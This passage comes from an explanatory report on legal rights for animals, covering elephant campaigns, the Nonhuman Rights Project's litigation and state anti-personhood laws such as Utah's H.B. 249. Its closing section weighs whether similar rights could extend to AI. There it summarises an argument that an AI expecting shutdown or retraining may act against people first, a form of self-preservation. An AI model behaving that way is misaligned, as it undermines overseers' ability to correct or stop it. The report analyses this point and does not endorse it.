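The Los Angeles effort concerned Billy and Tina, the last two elephants at the city's zoo. In its *Letter in Support of Retiring Billy and Tina to a Sanctuary* (May 2025), the Los Angeles County Bar Association's Animal Law Section asked the city council to support moving them to an accredited sanctuary. The section also wanted the zoo to stop breeding and acquiring elephants. These measures would have applied to two animals and one zoo's policy, and would not have given elephants a general right.

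The zoo sent Billy and Tina to the Tulsa Zoo in Oklahoma instead. Los Angeles Councilmember Bob Blumenfield condemned the secrecy of the move and said that advocacy groups had been ready to pay for a sanctuary, according to his office's *Councilmember Blumenfield condemns secret move*. In Defense of Animals' *LA Zoo betrays public trust and ships elephants off* argued that Tulsa's new exhibit was unfit for even one elephant, let alone seven.

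The Los Angeles Zoo closed its elephant exhibit that year. This left the city with no captive elephants, as the campaigners had wanted, but both animals were still in a zoo elsewhere. Ojai's ordinance would allow the same result, since an owner can comply by taking an elephant out of town. New York's bill is meant to prevent this by barring relocation to a zoo that exhibits elephants. It also requires the owner to send the city a notarised statement within ten days saying where the animal went.

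### The Strategic Initiatives department

In 2026 the NhRP launched a Strategic Initiatives department to look for new ways to establish rights for animals. It describes the department as a "foray into new litigation and related interventions", and the department's published programme mentions no bills.

One part of the programme looks for ways around the procedural rules that stop judges from hearing animals' cases, for instance by getting courts to accept animals as plaintiffs. Another uses existing cruelty laws. In January 2026 the NhRP filed a habeas corpus petition for about 2,000 beagles at Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin, arguing that the state's cruelty statute gives each dog a right to be free from cruelty. If a court agreed, the NhRP would have secured an enforceable statutory right without having to persuade a legislature to enact one.

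The department also works on the status of pets as family members. In *DeBlase v. Hill*, a New York case, a woman sought damages for the distress of seeing a car kill her son's dog at a crosswalk. The NhRP filed two briefs supporting her in 2024, and the judge relied on them extensively in ruling that the law could treat a dog as immediate family. The success is modest because the damages compensate the human who saw the dog die. It also came from a court, while the New York City bill did not get past committee in the same period.

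Legislation has also become less visible in what the NhRP tells its supporters. In June 2025 it told them in *Happy the elephant* (2025) that it was working to pass the New York bill. Its email about Happy that December discussed a habeas petition for elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo and asked readers to write to the Bronx Zoo's director, but did not mention the bill, which Hanif reintroduced two months later. By August 2026 the main menu on the NhRP's homepage listed litigation, education and strategic initiatives, but not legislation. The new department's section of the page has a picture of the US Capitol, perhaps left over from a legislative programme that used to be there.

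The NhRP seems to treat litigation as its main work and to pursue legislation when a willing politician appears. But a website menu is weak evidence of how an organisation spends its money, and lobbying often happens out of public view. A practical reason for favouring litigation is that the NhRP's lawyers can file a petition whenever they are ready, while a bill needs a sponsor and then a majority. In New York, Hanif has been trying to assemble a majority since 2023. The balance may shift again under new leadership. Christopher Berry was still executive director in July 2026, but Jessica Almy held the post by October, according to Holt's *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant* (2026).

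## Can legislatures settle the legal status of animals and AI?

While the NhRP was looking for legislators who would give animals rights, some states were passing anti-personhood laws, which forbid recognising certain nonhuman things as legal persons. Utah's H.B. 249, which took effect in May 2024, lists both animals and artificial intelligence, and the NhRP is challenging it in court.

### Utah's H.B. 249

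Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, including animals, plants, land, bodies of water, weather, astronomical objects and artificial intelligence. The ban applies to courts, city councils, the Legislature and any agency that makes rules or decides cases. The word "recognize" matters because a judge who agreed with the NhRP would probably claim to be recognising a common-law right that the animal already had.

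Representative Walt Brooks introduced the bill while activists were promoting a law to recognise the Great Salt Lake's right to exist, according to Mother Jones' *Utah Supports "Personhood" for Corporations, but Maybe Not Forests*. The House passed it by 58 votes to 11. Brooks also told a hearing about "a beloved elephant in New York City" whose supporters wanted personhood for her. He meant Happy, who had lost her case about a year and a half earlier. In a 2024 letter to supporters, the Nonhuman Rights Project took the bill as a sign that its growing support had worried its opponents. The lake campaign seems a likelier cause, since it was in Utah and sought legislation.

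Utah's H.B. 249 may not stop a city there from copying Ojai's ordinance. The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", or of a person other than an individual. The NhRP reads this as a ban on granting even one right, but a council could argue that the phrase means the full set of rights and obligations, and that freedom from confinement is only one of them. New York City's elephant bill would not raise this question, because it gives elephants no rights and H.B. 249 does not prevent a captivity ban.

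### The NhRP's lawsuit

On 29 January 2025 the NhRP and Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer, sued Utah, its governor and its attorney general. They had no animal client and asked only for a declaration that H.B. 249 violates the state's constitution. Their main argument, in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), is that the law breaches the separation of powers. Utah's constitution forbids one branch of government from exercising the functions of another. The NhRP argues that deciding common-law rights is a core function of courts, and that through H.B. 249 the legislature tells judges how to rule before anyone has brought a case.

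It relies partly on a 2019 decision of the Utah Supreme Court, *Vega*. A state law had required patients to get a certificate from a licensing agency before suing for malpractice. The court struck down the requirement because it let the agency end claims that were for judges to decide. The comparison is imperfect because the agency was judging individual patients' claims, while H.B. 249 sets a general rule, as legislatures normally do.

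The Utah Attorney General's Office made that point in its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), citing another 2019 ruling that the legislature may adapt or reverse the courts' common-law decisions. This is a strong answer, and the NhRP partly concedes it in its complaint by accepting that the legislature may "create, define, and modernize the law". But the state claimed this power only over decisions that rest on the common law and not on the constitution. If a Utah court found that the state constitution protected an animal, H.B. 249 could not override that ruling.

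The NhRP's second claim is weaker. Utah's constitution forbids the Legislature from irrevocably granting any "franchise, privilege or immunity", and the NhRP argues that H.B. 249 permanently rules out personhood. The state replied that a later legislature can amend or repeal the law. H.B. 249 also doesn't grant anything to anyone. Its ban has little practical effect on the Legislature, because lawmakers who wanted to give an animal a right could repeal the ban in the same bill, which judges and city councils cannot do.

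The other important claim involves pet trusts, which Utah allows and which the NhRP had already used in New York to argue that some animals are persons. If a trust's beneficiary must be a person, H.B. 249 abolishes the lawsuits that enforce pet trusts without replacing them, which the NhRP says violates the constitution's guarantee of open courts. The state answered that the guarantee protects people, not animals. A judge could avoid the conflict by holding that a pet trust does not make the pet a person.

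The NhRP also argues that the law leaves the status of corporations in doubt. Brooks, its sponsor, added to the doubt by refusing to say whether corporate personhood should survive and by describing the bill's intent as "to define personhood as a human being". The text is clearer, because it refers to persons "other than an individual", which implies that some nonhuman persons exist, and it doesn't list corporations among the entities denied personhood.

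The suit may fail before a judge reaches any of these questions. Plaintiffs normally need standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. The NhRP relied on an exception for issues of great public importance, but the legislature then voted to abolish it, effective 7 May 2025. The state asked the judge to take that into account. The state also argued that someone with a pet trust to defend would be a better plaintiff, and that there was "no public clamor" for animals to have human rights.

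The NhRP opposed the motion on 4 April. It argued that it had standing and was not asking the court to decide whether animals have rights (Davis, 2025, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*). The case was still pending in November 2025 (State Bar of Michigan, 2025, *Animal Law Section Newsletter*). If the court dismissed it for lack of standing, the law's validity would remain undecided until someone with a more direct interest sued, perhaps on behalf of a captive chimpanzee in Utah.

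### Other states

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, argued for the law on the grounds that property rights include the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. This explains why a law would list chimpanzees, rivers and software together, since an owner could lose some control over any of them that gained rights.

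The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Unlike Utah's law, it expressly preserves the status of corporations and municipalities. The Idaho provision appears in a chapter on parties to lawsuits, which suggests that legislators were mainly worried about who could sue.

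North Dakota followed in 2023 by excluding much the same things from its general definition of "person". This may be the most effective method, because courts often decide these cases by interpreting that word in a statute. The Colorado Supreme Court did so in January 2025 when it ruled against five elephants in a case that, the ABA Journal reported, came down to "whether an elephant is a person". A legislature can change the answer in either direction by amending the definition.

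Ohio's H.B. 469, introduced in 2025, concerns only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property and running companies. A legislature can decide what legal consequences sentience should have, but it can't settle by a vote whether a system is sentient. If the bill passed and evidence later showed that some AI systems were sentient, the statute's declaration would be false.

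In 2026, Hawaiʻi's legislature voted down SB 3323, which would have given all coral reefs and watersheds the "rights, powers, and protections of a legal person", according to Pardo's *Coral Reefs Won’t Enjoy “Personhood” Legal Rights in Hawaii*. Any individual could have sued on a reef's behalf to stop harmful activity and to obtain a restoration plan and long-term monitoring. Each suit would have needed a "science-backed claim", but the bill also directed courts to grant standing liberally.

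Hawaiʻi's appeals judges had referred the NhRP to this same legislature in the Honolulu elephants' case. The reef bill's defeat is a poor guide to how an elephant bill would do there, because a right for elephants would affect one zoo, while full personhood for every reef and watershed, enforceable by anyone, could affect fishing, building and farming across the islands.

### Which branch should decide?

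Many judges who rule against the NhRP think the decision belongs to legislators. In December 2023 a Colorado trial judge, Eric Bentley, dismissed the case of the five elephants and wrote that the NhRP's project was "appropriately directed to the legislature", as Duane Morris (2023) reported. Bentley assumed that elephants are autonomous and cannot function normally in captivity. According to the NhRP's letter, he also acknowledged a double standard "based on nothing more than biological prejudice". But he thought existing law required him to dismiss the case.

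The democratic argument for this position is that giving animals rights would affect farmers, pet owners and researchers, who can vote out a legislator but usually have much less control over a judge. Utah's lawyers went further, treating the passage of H.B. 249 as evidence that most Utahns oppose personhood for animals. That evidence is weak because legislators were voting on a single bill that covered lakes, weather and AI as well as animals.

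A better argument for legislatures is that they can draw arbitrary lines. Utah's lawyers asked whether dolphins deserve rights more than dogs, whether dogs deserve them more than squirrels, and how ants compare. The New York majority had the same worry in Happy's case. Ojai's council avoided the problem by naming only elephants. A legislature can also grant an animal one right without otherwise changing its legal status, which should reassure people who fear that personhood will bring every human right.

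The complaint that these cases waste judges' time is less persuasive. According to the lawyer's blog inversecondemnation (2026), appeals like the one for Mari and Vaigai delay "legitimate litigants" in Hawaiʻi. The court's opinion in that case was six pages long, so it probably did not delay anyone much.

One argument for going to court is that animals can't vote, lobby or threaten to withhold a donation. Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, quotes Steven Wise's remark that they can "neither fight nor write". A legislature may ignore them indefinitely, but a court has to give some answer to a petition. In its complaint, the NhRP quotes a Utah judge's warning that elected branches respond to volatile public opinion, and argues that judges should be free to apply the law without such pressure. Courts also have a particular responsibility for unlawful confinement, because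 habeas corpus exists so that prisoners don't have to wait for politicians to sympathize with them.

Legislatures do still protect beings who can't vote when enough voters care about them. Utah's code gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as born persons, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article comparing AI and embryos. Cruelty laws, pet trusts and the Ojai ordinance all came from legislators. In Ojai it helped that, according to the NhRP's letter, one of its supporters had become a councilmember. The habeas cases, by contrast, have not yet freed an animal. In 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear the case of seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. Justice Elizabeth Welch would have granted review because of the scientific evidence about chimpanzees' minds, according to *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees From Zoo*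 (Coleman, 2026).

Courts and legislatures can also work together. The Nonhuman Rights Project is trying this in its case for the Wisconsin beagles by relying on an existing cruelty law. This partly answers the objection that judges are inventing policy, because legislators have already decided that the treatment is wrong. But legislators also chose to have prosecutors enforce the law.

Prall argues that both legislatures and judges can recognise basic rights for sentient animals, including rights to bodily integrity and some degree of liberty. He draws on the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements, such as basic rights, standing to sue and legal duties. A human infant has only some of these. On this view, an animal can have a basic right before it has the other elements.

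In its complaint, the NhRP maintains that a single right is enough to make an animal a legal person. It quotes Kurki's description of how lawyers usually understand legal personhood, although his own theory challenges that understanding. On the NhRP's view, Utah's H.B. 249 bans every right for every animal. If personhood is instead a bundle, and one right is not enough, a Utah court or council could perhaps grant an animal a basic right without breaking the law. The NhRP's theory thus makes H.B. 249 more damaging to animals than Prall's does, but reading the law broadly also helps the NhRP argue that it is unconstitutional.

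### How a state can override a city

A city gets its lawmaking power from its state, which can usually take some of it back through what lawyers call preemption. A state can do this expressly, as Utah did by including the legislative bodies of its "political subdivisions" in H.B. 249. Florida, Ohio and Idaho have also passed bills to stop localities from giving rights to nature, according to Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. Even if a state law doesn't mention cities, a court can find that it preempts a local law that conflicts with it.

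Ojai's ordinance is exposed to both risks. California's constitution lets cities make ordinances that do not conflict with the state's general laws. If California passed its own version of H.B. 249, that law would probably override the elephants' right to bodily liberty. Ojai might be able to keep the prohibition on confining them by rewriting the ordinance as an ordinary captivity ban. The state's 2019 circus law poses less of a threat, since someone can obey both it and the ordinance.

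A court can also strike down a local law that state law doesn't preempt. In 2019 Toledo, Ohio, voted to give Lake Erie rights and to let residents sue on its behalf. A federal court struck the measure down the next year because it was unconstitutionally vague. Pardo quotes the judge's complaint that it used "language that sounds powerful but has no practical meaning". An elephant's owner could make a similar objection to Ojai's ban on "restricted choice", but would find it harder to argue that the ban is unclear if the elephant is kept in a locked pen.

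### Would an Ojai-type law work for AI?

A law granting rights could not treat animals and AI alike, as the anti-personhood laws do. Ojai's ordinance doesn't mention AI, so applying its structure to AI requires inference.

The council first had to say who would hold the right. Elephants belong to a recognised biological family, and an official can count them. A legislature writing about AI would have to decide whether the holder was a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), each running copy, or an agent that keeps its memory from one task to the next. If each copy counted, a company could quickly create thousands of rights-holders and violate their rights by closing a program. If only the weights counted, a developer might satisfy the law by storing the file and never running it. The existing bans in Utah and Idaho don't help, because neither defines artificial intelligence.

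Legislators would also need to write a different right for AI. If Ojai's right to bodily liberty applied word for word to a model, developers would be forbidden to test the model in an isolated computer system, retrain it or shut it down. These are some of the main ways to keep a dangerous system under control.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems other rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AI can suffer. An AI with its own goals and no rights expects people to switch it off or retrain it, so it may do best by acting against them first. People who expect this have a reason to strike first too. If the AI can trade and keep what it earns, both sides have something to lose from conflict. An obvious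 objection is that trade would also let the AI accumulate money and influence, which could make a later conflict worse. Ohio's H.B. 469 would rule out the proposal by forbidding AI systems to own property.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up and assign to solve particular problems. A legislature might, for example, make an AI agent with no identifiable owner answerable for the damage it causes. This approach suits legislatures better than courts, because a statute can create a register or an insurance requirement along with the new status.

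AI changes the argument about duties on which the NhRP's chimpanzee and elephant clients lost. An AI system with an account could pay damages, which an elephant can't, so in this respect AI resembles a corporation more than an elephant does, even though the evidence that elephants can suffer is much stronger. Utah's law defines personhood as rights "and obligations", so, read broadly, it also forbids the state's courts and agencies to hold an AI system itself responsible for anything. Its supporters may be content with that, because people could otherwise blame their software for harm they caused themselves.

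Ojai's ordinance places the duty on any person who confines an elephant. With AI, it would be harder to identify who owes the duty. One company may train a model, another may run it on its servers, and a customer may give it instructions. If the weights are public, thousands of people may have copies. Ojai's right also exists only within the city, which makes sense for an elephant because it has a definite location. A city would be a poor place to start with AI, because a model answering a question from Ojai may be running in another state.

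Enforcing a law that protects AI would require access that normally only the developer has. A police officer in Ojai can see an elephant in a pen, but an inspector checking on a model would need its logs and perhaps its weights. Private enforcement would help if the authorities were reluctant, as New York's agencies were over Happy, but someone would still have to represent the AI. Unlike an elephant, a model can describe its treatment in words, but its developer has trained it in what to say, so a court would need independent evidence.

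A law protecting AI systems would need exceptions for testing, security and emergency shutdown. Narrow exceptions could prevent a developer from stopping a dangerous system, while broad ones could let a developer justify almost any treatment as a safety measure. Ojai partly avoided this problem by relying on an outside body to accredit sanctuaries. A legislature would have to find or create a similar body for AI and give it enough access to check developers' reasons for using an exception.
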